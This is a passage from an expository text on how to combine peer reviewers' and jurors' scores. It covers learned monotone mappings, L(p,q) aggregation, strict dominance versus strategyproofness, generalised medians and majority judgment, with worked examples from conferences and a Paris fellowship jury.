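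This overlap doesn't validate the method, because it measures agreement with the decisions the method is supposed to improve. If commensuration bias caused some bad decisions, a method that corrected them would have to select different papers. The 135 replacements could all be corrections or all be new mistakes. Noothigattu and colleagues say they aren't trying to maximize the overlap, and that it only shows the method isn't drastically different from current practice. They also believe their selection is better than the conference's, but the study has no independent measure of quality to support this.

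The overlap is also a poor guide to which loss function to use. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the papers that different losses would select:

| Loss | Share of papers in common with L(1,1) |
|---|---|
| L(2,1) | 96.1% |
| L(2,2) | 88.0% |
| L(1,3) | 82.7% |
| L(3,3) | 82.1% |

L(2,1) selects almost the same papers as L(1,1), even though it violates the weak-dominance axiom. Switching from L(1,1) to L(3,3) would replace about 116 papers, nearly as many as switching from the conference's decisions to L(1,1). The choice of loss can therefore affect many authors, but these numbers can't show which loss is right.

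Noothigattu and colleagues also report that the mapping differs from a reviewer's recommendations by an average of 0.47 points, and conclude that it represents the community reasonably well. However, they measured this on the same reviews they used to learn the mapping. Five criteria with ten possible scores each give 100,000 combinations, so a flexible function can match many individual reviews closely. They reply that this isn't overfitting, because the mapping is meant to combine these reviewers' opinions and not to predict new ones. That is a fair defense of the method, but the small average error is less impressive when measured on the same reviews.

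The mapping shows that technical quality and significance had a large, roughly linear effect on reviewers' recommendations. Writing and relevance mattered mainly when they were very good or very bad.

### Strict dominance when *p* = *q* > 1

Barceló and colleagues object that L(1,1) ties papers such as one scored 8, 8, 3, 8 and another scored 8, 8, 9, 8. They prove that L(*p*,*q*) aggregation satisfies both consensus and the strict-dominance axiom whenever *p* and *q* are equal, finite and greater than 1. They keep the two simplifying assumptions in this proof.

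When *p* = *q*, the loss is smallest when the sum of all the errors raised to the power *p* is smallest. We can again treat each paper separately and choose the aggregate *s* that minimizes

*E*(*s*) = Σᵢ |*yᵢ* − *s*|ᵖ

Let *D* be the sum of (*s* − *yᵢ*)^(*p*−1) over the scores below *s*, and let *U* be the sum of (*yᵢ* − *s*)^(*p*−1) over the scores above *s*. We can think of *D* as a downward pull on *s* and *U* as an upward pull.

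1. The slope of *E* at *s* is *p*(*D* − *U*). As *s* rises, the distances to lower scores grow and the distances to higher scores shrink, so the slope always increases. It is therefore zero at exactly one point, which is the aggregate.
2. Suppose that *a* strictly permuted-dominates *b*. After sorting, we can turn *b*'s scores into *a*'s by raising at least one of them and lowering none.
3. Keep *s* at *b*'s aggregate, where *D* = *U*, while raising the scores. Every increase makes *D* smaller, *U* larger, or both. The slope for *a*'s scores is therefore negative at this point.
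4. A negative slope means that *E* is still falling, so *a*'s aggregate must be higher than *b*'s.

If the dominance isn't strict, the two papers have the same scores, possibly in a different order, so their aggregates are equal. The aggregates are also monotone in the criteria scores, for the same reason as under L(1,1).

The proof also shows why the median is different. When *p* = 1, the exponent *p* − 1 is 0, so *D* and *U* only count how many scores are below and above *s*. Raising a 3 to a 7 when the aggregate is 8 changes neither count. For any larger *p*, *D* and *U* also depend on how far the scores are from *s*. With *p* = 2, *D* equals *U* when the total distances to the lower and higher scores are equal, which happens at the mean.

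The size of *p* determines how much a distant score matters:

| *p* = *q* | Aggregate of 8, 8, 3, 8 | Aggregate of 8, 8, 9, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 1.1 | 7.99992 | 8.00002 |
| 1.5 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 6.75 | 8.25 |
| 3 | 6.17 | 8.37 |

Every row except the first is compatible with the strict-dominance axiom. With *p* = 1.1, however, the papers' aggregates differ by only about 0.0001, a difference that would disappear if the conference rounded to two decimal places. With *p* = 3, a single low score reduces the first paper's aggregate by almost two points, although three of its four reviewers gave it an 8. Someone who accepts Barceló and colleagues' objection therefore still has to decide how much influence a dissenting reviewer should have. None of these alternatives is strategyproof, because they all have *q* > 1.

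### Conference use since 2022

The organizers of AAAI 2022 used a learned mapping to find unusual reviews, as Gouk and Shah describe in *Mitigating Subjectivity in Peer Review via Artificial Intelligence*. Reviewers scored eight criteria and gave an overall recommendation. During the final decision phase, the organizers learned one mapping from all the reviews and compared its output with each reviewer's recommendation. In 177 reviews the two differed by at least 2 points on a 10-point scale, and the largest difference was 7. The organizers notified the people handling those papers, whose role resembled that of a journal's associate editors.

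This is a cautious way to use the method, because a person can check whether the reviewer had a good reason to depart from the mapping, such as a problem that none of the criteria cover. Some biased reviews will escape detection because, as Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge, a reviewer may decide on the recommendation first and then choose criteria scores to fit it.

Gouk and Shah also looked for inconsistencies between pairs of reviews. They call a pair inconsistent in either of these cases:

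- One review has criteria scores that are at least as high throughout and higher somewhere, but its recommendation is not higher.
- The two reviews have identical criteria scores but different recommendations.

Gouk and Shah state that the method's design ensured that the new recommendations had no such inconsistencies. Monotonicity alone doesn't guarantee this, because it allows two reviews to get the same recommendation even when one has better criteria scores. In the earlier example, L(1,1) gave a 5 to both the review with criteria scores of 6 and 7 and the one with 5 and 6. The method does rule out different recommendations for identical criteria scores, and lower recommendations for better ones. They conclude that the deployment was successful, but their results concern the number of unusual reviews, not whether the notifications led to better decisions.

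Several AI conferences and admissions processes have since used the method, according to Kitch and Shah's *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026), which doesn't name them. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) also used it to study reviewing, in an experiment at the AI conference NeurIPS 2022. Evaluators judged the quality of reviews on four criteria and overall. The researchers fitted a monotone mapping to these judgments and used its loss to measure subjectivity. A higher loss meant that the evaluators differed more in how they combined the criteria.

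Kitch and Shah take a statistical approach instead of an axiomatic one. They assume that individual reviews reflect a true community mapping with some noise, and they try to estimate that mapping. Their method is a form of isotonic regression, which fits a monotone function by minimizing squared errors. They add a penalty that pulls the function toward a linear one, and choose the size of the penalty by testing predictions on held-out reviews. This addresses the risk of overfitting more directly than the IJCAI study did. Kitch and Shah argue that axioms may be unnecessary when the main goal is a good estimate or prediction, as when a company predicts product ratings.

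They applied this method to 75,859 reviews from ICLR 2026, another AI conference, where reviewers scored contribution, soundness and presentation from 1 to 4. The best penalty was zero, because reviewers' recommendations were clearly not a weighted sum of the criteria. One more point on a criterion added about 0.4 points to the overall recommendation if the other criteria were scored 1 or 2, but about 1.2 points if they were scored 3 or 4. Without the penalty, minimizing squared errors over all monotone functions is the same as L(2,2) aggregation. Under Noothigattu and colleagues' simplifying assumptions, each paper's aggregate would then be its mean recommendation.

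The median gap between a reviewer's recommendation and the mapping's was about 0.8 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Some of this gap comes from the scale rather than from commensuration bias, because ICLR reviewers could give only even numbers, while the mapping can give any number. A reviewer who fully agrees with a mapped score of 5 still has to give a 4 or a 6.

Kitch and Shah also estimate that, if the conference accepted the papers with the highest mean recommendations, replacing the original recommendations with those from the mapping would change 16% of decisions. This estimate has the same rounding problem, and many papers were close enough to the threshold for small changes to matter. In the same model, moving one randomly chosen reviewer's recommendation by a single step of 2 points would change the decision for about 30% of papers.

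## Strict dominance when evaluators score strategically

Suppose a committee uses the mean of two reviewers' scores. Reviewer 1 thinks a paper deserves a 5, and Reviewer 2 has given it a 6. If Reviewer 1 honestly reports 5, the mean is 5.5, but if they report 4, the mean is 5.

Reviewer 2 can then raise their score to bring the mean back toward 6. If both reviewers keep adjusting on a scale from 0 to 10, they end up reporting 0 and 10, for a mean of 5, and neither can gain by changing their report. The result would be the same if Reviewer 2 thought the paper deserved a 9. So the mean satisfies the strict-dominance axiom for the scores reviewers report, but not necessarily for the scores they think the paper deserves.

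The lower median of 5 and 6 is 5, and neither reviewer can bring it closer to their own score by misreporting.

### Generalised medians

The median is one of a large family of rules with this protection. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied people who each have a favorite value and like a value less the further it lies from that favorite on either side. Someone with such *single-peaked* preferences may mind a score that is too high more than one that is too low.

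In *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011) state Moulin's result for rules that choose one number, use only each person's favorite value, and ignore who reported which value. With *n* people, such a rule is strategyproof if and only if it takes the median of their *n* reports and *n* + 1 fixed numbers. Rules of this form are called *generalised medians*, and the fixed numbers work like the votes of imaginary evaluators.

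Consensus requires the lowest fixed number to be at the bottom of the scale and the highest to be at the top. These two cancel out, which leaves *n* − 1 numbers to choose. With four reviewers and a scale from 0 to 10, some of the options are:

| Fixed numbers | Rule | 8, 8, 3, 8 | 8, 8, 9, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | Minimum | 3 | 8 |
| 0, 0, 10 | Lower median | 8 | 8 |
| 10, 10, 10 | Maximum | 8 | 9 |
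| 2.5, 5, 7.5 | Evenly spaced | 7.5 | 8 |

The evenly spaced version gives different scores to the two papers that tie under the ordinary median. It still violates strict dominance, because a paper with scores 8, 8, 4, 8 also gets 7.5.

Another advantage of evenly spaced numbers is that the aggregate equals the mean if every reviewer gives either a 0 or a 10. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, report a proof by Freeman and colleagues that no other anonymous, continuous and strategyproof rule has this property. When reviewers score honestly, the evenly spaced median also gives the same result that strategic reviewers reach under the mean. If three strategic reviewers want an 8 and one wants a 3, they end up reporting 10, 10, 10 and 0, which average 7.5. A committee that expects this behavior could use the evenly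 spaced median instead.

### Why strict dominance conflicts with strategyproofness

Barceló and colleagues prove that no continuous rule can satisfy consensus, strict dominance and strategyproofness together. A rule is continuous if small changes in the scores cause only small changes in the aggregates. The proof needs two reviewers and two papers.

1. Let the first paper have scores of 4 and 6. Both reviewers give the second paper the same score, *x*, so by consensus its aggregate is *x*.
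2. If *x* is 4, the first paper strictly dominates the second, so the first paper's aggregate is above 4. If *x* is 6, the second paper strictly dominates the first, so the first paper's aggregate is below 6.
3. As *x* rises from 4 to 6, the first paper's aggregate therefore starts above *x* and ends below it. By continuity, there is some value *c* between 4 and 6 at which both papers have an aggregate of *c*.
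4. Now suppose that Reviewer 1 honestly thinks both papers deserve *c*, while Reviewer 2 gives the first paper a 6 and the second a *c*. The second paper's aggregate is *c*, by consensus. The first paper strictly dominates it, so the first paper's aggregate is above *c*.
5. If Reviewer 1 reports 4 for the first paper, the scores are the same as in step 3, and both aggregates are *c*. These are exactly Reviewer 1's true scores, so the false report has helped.

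| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paper, honest report | *c* | 6 | above *c* |
| First paper, false report | 4 | 6 | *c* |
| Second paper | *c* | *c* | *c* |

For the mean, *c* is 5, and the first paper is the one in the opening example. The proof extends to larger panels if the additional reviewers copy Reviewer 2. When *p* and *q* are equal and greater than 1, L(*p*,*q*) aggregation satisfies strict dominance, so by the same proof it isn't strategyproof.

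Weak dominance wouldn't be enough for step 4, because it allows the first paper's aggregate to equal *c*, as it does under the lower median.

The result assumes that scores can vary continuously and that reviewers want the aggregates to be close to their own scores. The proof doesn't cover discontinuous rules, but a rule that calculates each paper's aggregate from that paper's scores alone must be continuous if it satisfies consensus and strategyproofness and reviewers care only about how far the aggregate is from their own score. Massó and Moreno de Barreda cite a 1983 result by Border and Jordan that implies this.

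We can also see the conflict directly, without assuming continuity, by asking what aggregate the scores 3 and 5 should get:

- Suppose the true scores are 3 and 4. By strict dominance over this list, two 4s must do better, so the aggregate is below 4. Reviewer 2 could raise it by reporting 5. To make sure this doesn't bring it closer to 4, the aggregate of 3 and 5 must be *above* 4.
- Suppose the true scores are 4 and 5. The aggregate is above 4, and Reviewer 1 could lower it by reporting 3. To make sure this doesn't bring it closer to 4, the aggregate of 3 and 5 must be *below* 4.

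No number is both above and below 4. This argument also covers conferences that allow only whole-number scores. It leaves open only discontinuous rules in which a paper's aggregate also depends on other papers' scores.

Some strategyproof rules are discontinuous. For example, a rule might give a paper a 2 if its median score is 5 or less and an 8 if its median is higher. Massó and Moreno de Barreda point out that such rules are useful when only some outcomes are possible. But the rule in this example violates consensus, since a paper with four 6s gets an 8.

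### Majority judgment

A committee can avoid part of the conflict by using the median for the grades and a more detailed comparison for the ranking. Balinski and Laraki's *majority judgment* does this by ranking alternatives by repeated medians. The British Academy uses it to elect new fellows, according to Laraki's *Electoral reform* (2022).

Balinski and Laraki's 2017 paper describes the ranking in terms of pairs of grades:

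1. Sort each alternative's grades from best to worst.
2. Compare the middle grades. If the number of grades is even, compare the two middle grades as a pair.
3. If these are the same for both alternatives, compare the next pair outward, with one grade from each side of the middle. Continue until a pair differs.
4. If one alternative's pair is at least as good in both places, that alternative ranks higher. Otherwise, one pair lies strictly inside the other, and the alternative with the narrower pair ranks higher.

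If no pair differs, the alternatives tie.

Balinski and Laraki defend preferring the narrower pair as a way to favor consensus. But the narrower pair also has the better lower grade, so preferring it is equivalent to comparing the lower grades first. A committee could instead compare the upper grades first, which would also satisfy strict dominance but would favor the wider pair.

Laraki describes majority judgment as an extension of the trimmed averages used in sports, because it discards as many high and low grades as it can while still separating the alternatives. It would separate the two dives that tied in the earlier example. Their middle three marks are the same, but the next marks outward are 8 and 7 for the first dive and 9 and 7.5 for the second, so the second dive ranks higher.

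### The LAMSADE jury

The Paris jury that graded six applicants for doctoral fellowships worked at LAMSADE, a laboratory at Université Paris-Dauphine. The six jurors chose a scale of Excellent, Very Good, Good, Passable and Insufficient, and gave these grades:

| | Juror 1 | Juror 2 | Juror 3 | Juror 4 | Juror 5 | Juror 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Excellent | Excellent | Very Good | Excellent | Excellent | Excellent |
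| B | Excellent | Very Good | Very Good | Very Good | Good | Very Good |
| C | Passable | Excellent | Good | Very Good | Very Good | Excellent |
| D | Very Good | Good | Passable | Good | Good | Good |
| E | Good | Passable | Very Good | Good | Good | Good |
| F | Very Good | Passable | Insufficient | Passable | Passable | Good |

Sorting each student's grades and pairing them from the middle outward gives:

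| | Middle pair | Next pair | Outer pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Excellent, Excellent | Excellent, Excellent | Excellent, Very Good |
| B | Very Good, Very Good | Very Good, Very Good | Excellent, Good |
| C | Very Good, Very Good | Excellent, Good | Excellent, Passable |
| D | Good, Good | Good, Good | Very Good, Passable |
| E | Good, Good | Good, Good | Very Good, Passable |
| F | Passable, Passable | Good, Passable | Very Good, Insufficient |

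The middle pairs put A first, B and C next, then D and E, and F last. D and E have the same grades, so they tie. B and C differ in the next pair, where B has two Very Goods and C has an Excellent and a Good. B's pair lies inside C's, so B ranks higher.

Strict dominance determines the order of 13 of the 15 pairs of students, and D and E must tie. So B against C is the only comparison that depends on the details of majority judgment. With 4 points for Excellent down to 0 for Insufficient, B would also be ahead on points, by 18 to 17. But if Excellent were worth 6 points, C would win by 21 to 20. Majority judgment uses only the order of the grades, so these point values don't affect its result.

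The ranking always respects strict dominance. If one alternative's sorted grades strictly dominate another's, they are at least as good in every place. So at the first pair of grades that differs, the dominant alternative is at least as good in both places and better in at least one, which ranks it higher.

### Manipulating the grade and the ranking

Majority judgment's published grade is strategyproof because it is a median. Balinski and Laraki add that a group can't manipulate it either if all the group's members want to move it in the same direction. For example, jurors who graded a student above the majority-grade can't raise it, even by acting together.

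The ranking is less secure. Balinski and Laraki prove that no method satisfying their conditions, which extend May's to grades, can protect the ranking completely:

1. Suppose that no voter can change the order of two candidates in their own favor by misreporting.
2. Let every voter who prefers one candidate give that candidate the top grade and the other the bottom grade. Voters who prefer the losing candidate can't change the result, by assumption. Voters who prefer the winner only strengthen the winner's lead.
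3. The candidate preferred by more voters now has more top grades and fewer bottom grades, so this candidate strictly dominates the other and must win.
4. The method therefore always agrees with majority rule, which can produce cycles. But the conditions require a transitive ranking.

Majority judgment does offer partial protection. In large electorates, Balinski and Laraki use a shortcut called the *majority-gauge*. If two candidates have the same majority-grade, the shortcut looks at the share of voters who graded each candidate above it and the share who graded each below it. The largest of these four shares decides. In the French poll from 2012, François Hollande and the centrist François Bayrou both had a majority-grade of Good:

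| | Above Good | Below Good |
|---|---|---|
| Hollande | 45.05% | 43.28% |
| Bayrou | 34.06% | 40.71% |

The largest share is the 45.05% who graded Hollande above Good, so Hollande ranks higher.

Suppose candidate A is ahead of B under this rule, but a voter prefers B and gave B the higher grade. The voter can help B only if they graded B at or below B's majority-grade. Since A's majority-grade is at least as high as B's, their grade for A is then already below A's majority-grade, and lowering it further has no effect. So a voter who can help B can't hurt A.

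Under the median, many judges with strong preferences can neither raise the score of the option they prefer nor lower the score of the other. Suppose four judges give X a 7 and Y a 6, while a fifth gives X a 5 and Y an 8. If the fifth judge reported 0 and 10 instead, the medians would still be 7 and 6. Under the mean, X leads 6.6 to 6.4 on the honest scores, but the same false report would put Y ahead 6.8 to 5.6.

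This theorem doesn't cover the full tie-breaking procedure, in which every grade can matter. In the LAMSADE jury, Jurors 2, 5 and 6 preferred C to B, and any one of them could have put C ahead by changing one grade by one step. Either Juror 2 or Juror 6 could have lowered B from Very Good to Good, or Juror 5 could have raised C from Very Good to Excellent. None of these changes would have affected either student's majority-grade. The same comparisons that make the ranking strict would have given the jurors this power.

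If we turn the ranking back into numbers, as Balinski and Laraki do with decimals, the numbers satisfy consensus and strict dominance, so they can't be strategyproof. But the gain from lying can be tiny. In the original example, a reviewer who gave the first paper an 8 could report a 9 and move its number about a millionth of a point closer to 8. A difference that small is harmless if the committee only needs a score, but it can decide a ranking.

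Balinski and Laraki also report that in one figure skating competition, any of the nine judges could have obtained exactly the ranking they wanted by changing their scores, if the competition had added up points. Majority judgment left them far fewer opportunities to manipulate the result. In Balinski and Laraki's simulations, based on ballots from several polls and experiments, the majority-gauge was also harder to manipulate than adding up points.

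### Objections to majority judgment

Under majority judgment, a judge can sometimes get a better result by staying home. De Swart gives an example of this *no-show paradox*, using a scale of Excellent, Very Good, Good, Acceptable, Poor and Reject:

| | First five judges | Sixth judge |
|---|---|---|
| X | Excellent, Very Good, Good, Poor, Poor | Poor |
| Y | Excellent, Very Good, Acceptable, Acceptable, Poor | Reject |

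With five judges, X wins because its median is Good and Y's is Acceptable. The sixth judge also prefers X. But with six judges, X's two middle scores are Good and Poor, while Y's are both Acceptable. Y wins because its middle scores are closer together.

According to De Swart, Balinski and Laraki reply that the sixth judge has a low opinion of both candidates and may be happy to see their grades fall. A judge who strongly preferred X and gave it a Good or better would have kept X ahead. This reply is plausible for a judge who cares mainly about grades, but not for one who has to choose between X and Y.

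Laraki also replies that every method that always elects a candidate who beats each of the others by majority vote has the same paradox. Critics therefore can't reasonably demand that a method both elect such a candidate and avoid the paradox, but someone who prefers the mean demands only that it avoid the paradox. Balinski and Laraki accept that adding up points does this, but they reject that method for other reasons, including how easy it is to manipulate.

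*Majority Judgment vs. Approval Voting* describes the paradox as practically impossible and proves that it can't occur with only three grades. The first claim is more convincing for elections than for panels of six. Even on a small panel, though, if X's grades already strictly dominate Y's, adding a judge who grades X at least as high as Y can't reverse the ranking, because X still has at least as many grades as Y at or above every threshold.

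Majority judgment can also disagree with majority rule. In the LAMSADE jury, three jurors preferred C to B, two preferred B to C, and one graded them equally. Laraki names this disagreement and the no-show paradox as the critics' two main objections, and lists Felsenthal and Machover's *The Majority Judgement voting procedure* (2008) among the critiques.

Balinski and Laraki reply that majority rule can choose a dominated candidate, so agreeing with it isn't always desirable. They also prove that the majority-gauge agrees with majority rule on polarized pairs if neither method produces a tie and the scale has enough grades to express every preference. Voters can't gain by misreporting on such pairs, which is true of no other method that meets their conditions.

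Neither reply explains why B should beat C, since neither student dominates the other and the pair isn't polarized. A better defense is that Juror 1 put B three grades above C, while the three jurors who preferred C each put C only one grade above B.

But majority judgment doesn't reliably reward strong preferences either:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Judge 5 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
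| First paper | 10 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Second paper | 7 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Four judges prefer the first paper by three points each and one prefers the second by a single point, yet the second paper wins. Strict dominance doesn't prevent this, since the second paper has the better middle score. The result is a serious problem for Balinski and Laraki's argument that majority rule ignores how much people care, because a large majority with stronger preferences loses.

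De Swart discusses another counterintuitive result. Suppose 51 of 100 voters grade A Excellent and 49 grade A Reject, while everyone grades B Very Good. A wins, because a majority thinks A is Excellent. Balinski and Laraki would accept this, since no majority thinks the same of B. If two of A's supporters lowered their grade to Very Good, B would win. (De Swart says that one would be enough, but A would then still have a middle pair of Excellent and Very Good.)

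### Choosing a rule

| | Mean | Median | Median with tie-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly dominant alternative | Always ranks higher | May tie | Always ranks higher |
| Published score | Easy to manipulate | Strategyproof | Strategyproof |
| Ranking | Easy to manipulate | Harder to manipulate | Harder to manipulate, except in close comparisons |
| What the scale must provide | Comparable gaps between scores | A shared order of grades | A shared order of grades |

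**The mean** is the best of the three if the evaluators have little reason to lie and the gaps between scores are meaningful. It is also the best if a few very low scores might point to a serious flaw, because those scores may not affect the median at all. On a scale from 0 to 10, one evaluator can move the mean by at most 2.5 points on a panel of four and half a point on a panel of twenty. Strategic scoring is therefore less of a concern on large panels, unless many evaluators do it.

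The median is a good choice when people will rely on the score itself, evaluators may try to pull it toward their own opinion, and ties are acceptable. For example, a journal that sends every paper with a median of 7 or more to an editor doesn't need to know which of two such papers is better.

**The median with tie-breaking** suits a committee that needs both a grade that is hard to manipulate and a ranking with few ties. It also suits verbal grades, which have no obvious numerical values. The committee should look again at pairs whose order one changed grade could reverse, such as B and C.

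The mean and the tie-broken median always agree when one alternative strictly dominates another, so a committee can check for dominance before debating which rule to use. In 2015, 16 members of Université Paris-Dauphine's Doctoral Council graded three candidates for a fellowship. The winner's grades dominated the runner-up's, which dominated the third-place candidate's, so either rule would have produced the same ranking.

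## When criteria scores differ or reviewers see only some papers

The theorems about L(*p*,*q*) aggregation assume that all reviewers give a paper the same criteria scores, so the learned function gives each paper a single value. Without this assumption, the function gives each review an *adjusted recommendation*, and a second step must combine these into one score per paper. Noothigattu and colleagues leave this step open in their theory. Barceló and colleagues choose the scores that minimize the same L(*p*,*q*) loss, measured from the adjusted recommendations. Each paper's score is then the mean of its adjusted recommendations if *p* = *q* = 2 and their lower median if *p* = *q* = 1.

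### Why the original axioms fail

Barceló and colleagues prove that for all finite *p* and *q*, this method violates consensus, weak dominance and strategyproofness. Their example for weak dominance has three reviewers, each of whom gives both papers the same recommendation. They specify only which criteria scores are equal and which are incomparable, so the scores for the two criteria here are illustrative:

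| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | L(2,2) aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria scores for *a* | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 4, 6 | |
| Criteria scores for *b* | 5, 5 | 6, 4 | 3, 7 | |
| Recommendation for each paper | 1 | 4 | 6 | |
| Adjusted recommendation for *a* | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10/3 |
| Adjusted recommendation for *b* | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Three of the six reviews have criteria scores of 5 and 5, so the function must give all three the same value, which is 2, the mean of their recommendations of 1, 1 and 4. The other reviews are not comparable with these or with each other, so their recommendations stay the same. Both papers received a 1, a 4 and a 6, so each dominates the other and weak dominance requires a tie, but *b* is ahead. (Barceló and colleagues print the two aggregates the wrong way round, which doesn't affect their conclusion.) The gap is larger under L(1,1), which gives 1 for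 *a* and 4 for *b*.

This result is defensible. Reviewers 1 and 2 gave *a* the same criteria scores, but Reviewer 2's recommendation was three points higher, and the method is meant to correct such differences. It leaves Reviewer 2's recommendation for *b* unchanged because no other review is comparable. The method is designed to use criteria scores as well as recommendations, while the original axiom uses only recommendations.

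The failure of consensus is harder to excuse. Suppose there is one criterion:

| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | criterion 1, recommendation 1 | criterion 3, recommendation 1 |
| *b* | criterion 2, recommendation 3 | criterion 4, recommendation 3 |

Reviewer 1 recommends a 3 for a criterion score of 2, while Reviewer 2 recommends a 1 for a criterion score of 3. No monotone function can match both. L(2,2) adjusts both recommendations to 2, so *a* gets 1.5 and *b* gets 2.5, although both reviewers gave *a* a 1 and *b* a 3. Under L(1,1), any shared value from 1 to 3 gives the same loss, and the tie-breaking rule selects 1. The adjusted recommendations for *b* are 1 and 3, with a lower median of 1, so the papers tie at 1 even though both reviewers put *b* two points ahead. The method therefore violates even weak Pareto, which the median satisfies when applied directly to the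 recommendations.

Reviewer 2 can also manipulate this result under L(1,1). If they report a 3 for *a* instead of a 1, the recommendations no longer conflict, and the aggregates are 1 for *a* and 3 for *b*, which are Reviewer 2's true recommendations. By inflating their score for *a*, Reviewer 2 has raised the aggregate for *b*, which can't happen if each paper gets the median of its own scores.

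### Axioms that include criteria scores

Barceló and colleagues respond by rewriting the axioms. Their consensus axiom requires that if all reviewers give a paper the same criteria scores and the same recommendation, the paper's aggregate is that recommendation. In their version of dominance, paper *a* dominates paper *b* if the reviewers can be matched one-to-one so that each review of *a* is at least as high as the matched review of *b* on every criterion and in its recommendation. The dominance is strict if any of these comparisons is strict.

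The new consensus axiom holds for all finite *p* and *q*. Suppose every reviewer gives paper *a* the criteria scores *x* and the recommendation *y*. Each reviewer's own mapping is monotone, so a reviewer who gives another paper criteria scores at least as high as *x* also gives it a recommendation of at least *y*. The same argument applies to lower criteria scores. Therefore, no other review forces the function to depart from *y* at *x*.

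The new weak-dominance axiom holds when *p* and *q* are equal and finite. A monotone function gives each review of *a* an adjusted recommendation at least as high as that of the matched review of *b*. The adjusted recommendations of *a* therefore permuted-dominate those of *b*, and the second step preserves this order.

Barceló and colleagues state this result for *p* = *q* = 1 and for all finite *p* and *q* greater than 1, but the second range is too wide. The earlier papers with recommendations of 2, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 0 give a counterexample if the only criterion score in each review equals its recommendation. The first step changes nothing, and the first paper dominates, but L(2,1.1) gives the first paper about 0.31 and the second about 0.33. For unequal values above 1, the result holds only if each review of *a* is at least as high as the *same* reviewer's review of *b*. Swapping aggregates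 that were in the wrong order would then not increase the loss, and because the loss has only one minimum, the wrong order cannot be the minimum.

The strict-dominance axiom doesn't return. Barceló and colleagues give an example with one criterion:

| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | high, recommendation 2 | middle, recommendation 3 |
| *b* | middle, recommendation 1 | low, recommendation 2 |

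The two reviews with a middle criterion score must get the same value, 2, halfway between 1 and 3. The high and low reviews already have recommendations of 2, and a function that is 2 everywhere is monotone, so every adjusted recommendation is 2 and the papers tie. Barceló and colleagues prove this for all finite *p* and *q* greater than 1, and L(1,1) gives the same result.

However, no method can satisfy both of the new axioms. Suppose every reviewer scores *a* 6 and *b* 5 on every criterion but recommends a 6 for both. Consensus requires both aggregates to be 6, while strict dominance requires *a* to be ahead. So failing strict dominance is not a serious objection by itself. The example with high, middle and low scores is more damaging because both reviewers also *recommend* *a* more highly, and the method erases that shared preference.

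### Jumps caused by small changes

The method is also discontinuous in the criteria scores. The following example has the structure that Barceló and colleagues use in their proof, with more extreme recommendations:

| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | criterion 1, recommendation 0 | criterion 3, recommendation 0 | criterion 3, recommendation 0 |
| *b* | criterion 2.99, recommendation 10 | criterion 1, recommendation 0 | criterion 4, recommendation 10 |

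Reviewer 1's 10 for *b* conflicts with the 0s that Reviewers 2 and 3 gave *a*, because they gave *a* slightly higher criterion scores. Under L(1,1), the function gives all three reviews their median, 0. The adjusted recommendations for *b* are 0, 0 and 10, so its aggregate is 0. If Reviewer 1 raises *b*'s criterion score from 2.99 to 3.01, the conflict disappears. The adjusted recommendations for *b* become 10, 0 and 10, and its aggregate jumps to 10.

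Under L(2,2) the jump is smaller, from 4.4 to 6.7, but *a* also falls from 2.2 to 0 even though none of its reviews changed.

Conferences usually collect criteria scores in whole numbers, so a reviewer can't make a change of 0.02. But changing the 2.99 to a 3 and then to a 4 would cause the same jump, so the problem remains. How much it matters depends on how many reviews the function is based on. ICLR 2026 had only 64 possible combinations of criteria scores, with about 1,200 reviews per combination on average, so one review could hardly change the function. At IJCAI 2017, the possible combinations far outnumbered the reviews, so a few reviews could determine parts of the function, as they do in the example.

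### A linear variant

These failures occur even with one criterion, so Barceló and colleagues attribute them to the method rather than to the difficulty of combining several criteria. They sketch an alternative as a proof of concept:

1. For each reviewer, fit a linear function from criteria scores to recommendations, with no negative coefficients.
2. Combine the reviewers' coefficients into one linear function.
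3. Combine each paper's criteria scores into one list, and apply the function to it.

Steps 2 and 3 use L(*p*,*q*) losses, so they take averages if *p* = *q* = 2. Suppose the high, middle and low criterion scores in the example are 2, 1 and 0. Reviewer 1's function is then *x* and Reviewer 2's is *x* + 2, so the average is *x* + 1. The mean criterion scores are 1.5 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*, so the papers no longer tie and their aggregate scores are 2.5 and 1.5.

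More generally, if *p* = *q* = 2 and every criterion has a positive weight in at least one reviewer's function, raising any criterion score raises the paper's aggregate when the function stays fixed. Barceló and colleagues conclude that the variant satisfies the new strict-dominance axiom if no criterion is ignored by all the reviewers, but the conclusion also requires at least one of the *criteria* comparisons to be strict, because the third step doesn't use the recommendations. Suppose paper *a* gets criterion scores of 5 and 3 from Reviewers 1 and 2, and paper *b* gets 3 and 5. The papers tie, even if Reviewer 1 recommended a 6 for a criterion score of 5 while Reviewer 2 recommended only a 5.

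The variant violates consensus, as must any method that satisfies the new strict-dominance axiom. For example, suppose three papers have criterion scores of 0, 1 and 2, and every reviewer recommends scores of 1, 1 and 4 for them. The line that minimizes the sum of squared errors gives them 0.5, 2 and 3.5, so the second paper gets a 2 although every reviewer recommended a 1.

In practice, many reviewers also write too few reviews to determine their functions. With five criteria, each reviewer's function has six coefficients, so at least six reviews are needed. At IJCAI 2017, 692 of the 1,725 reviewers wrote fewer. Many functions fit such a reviewer's recommendations equally well. This also undermines Barceló and colleagues' argument that the variant is continuous, which assumes a unique best fit.

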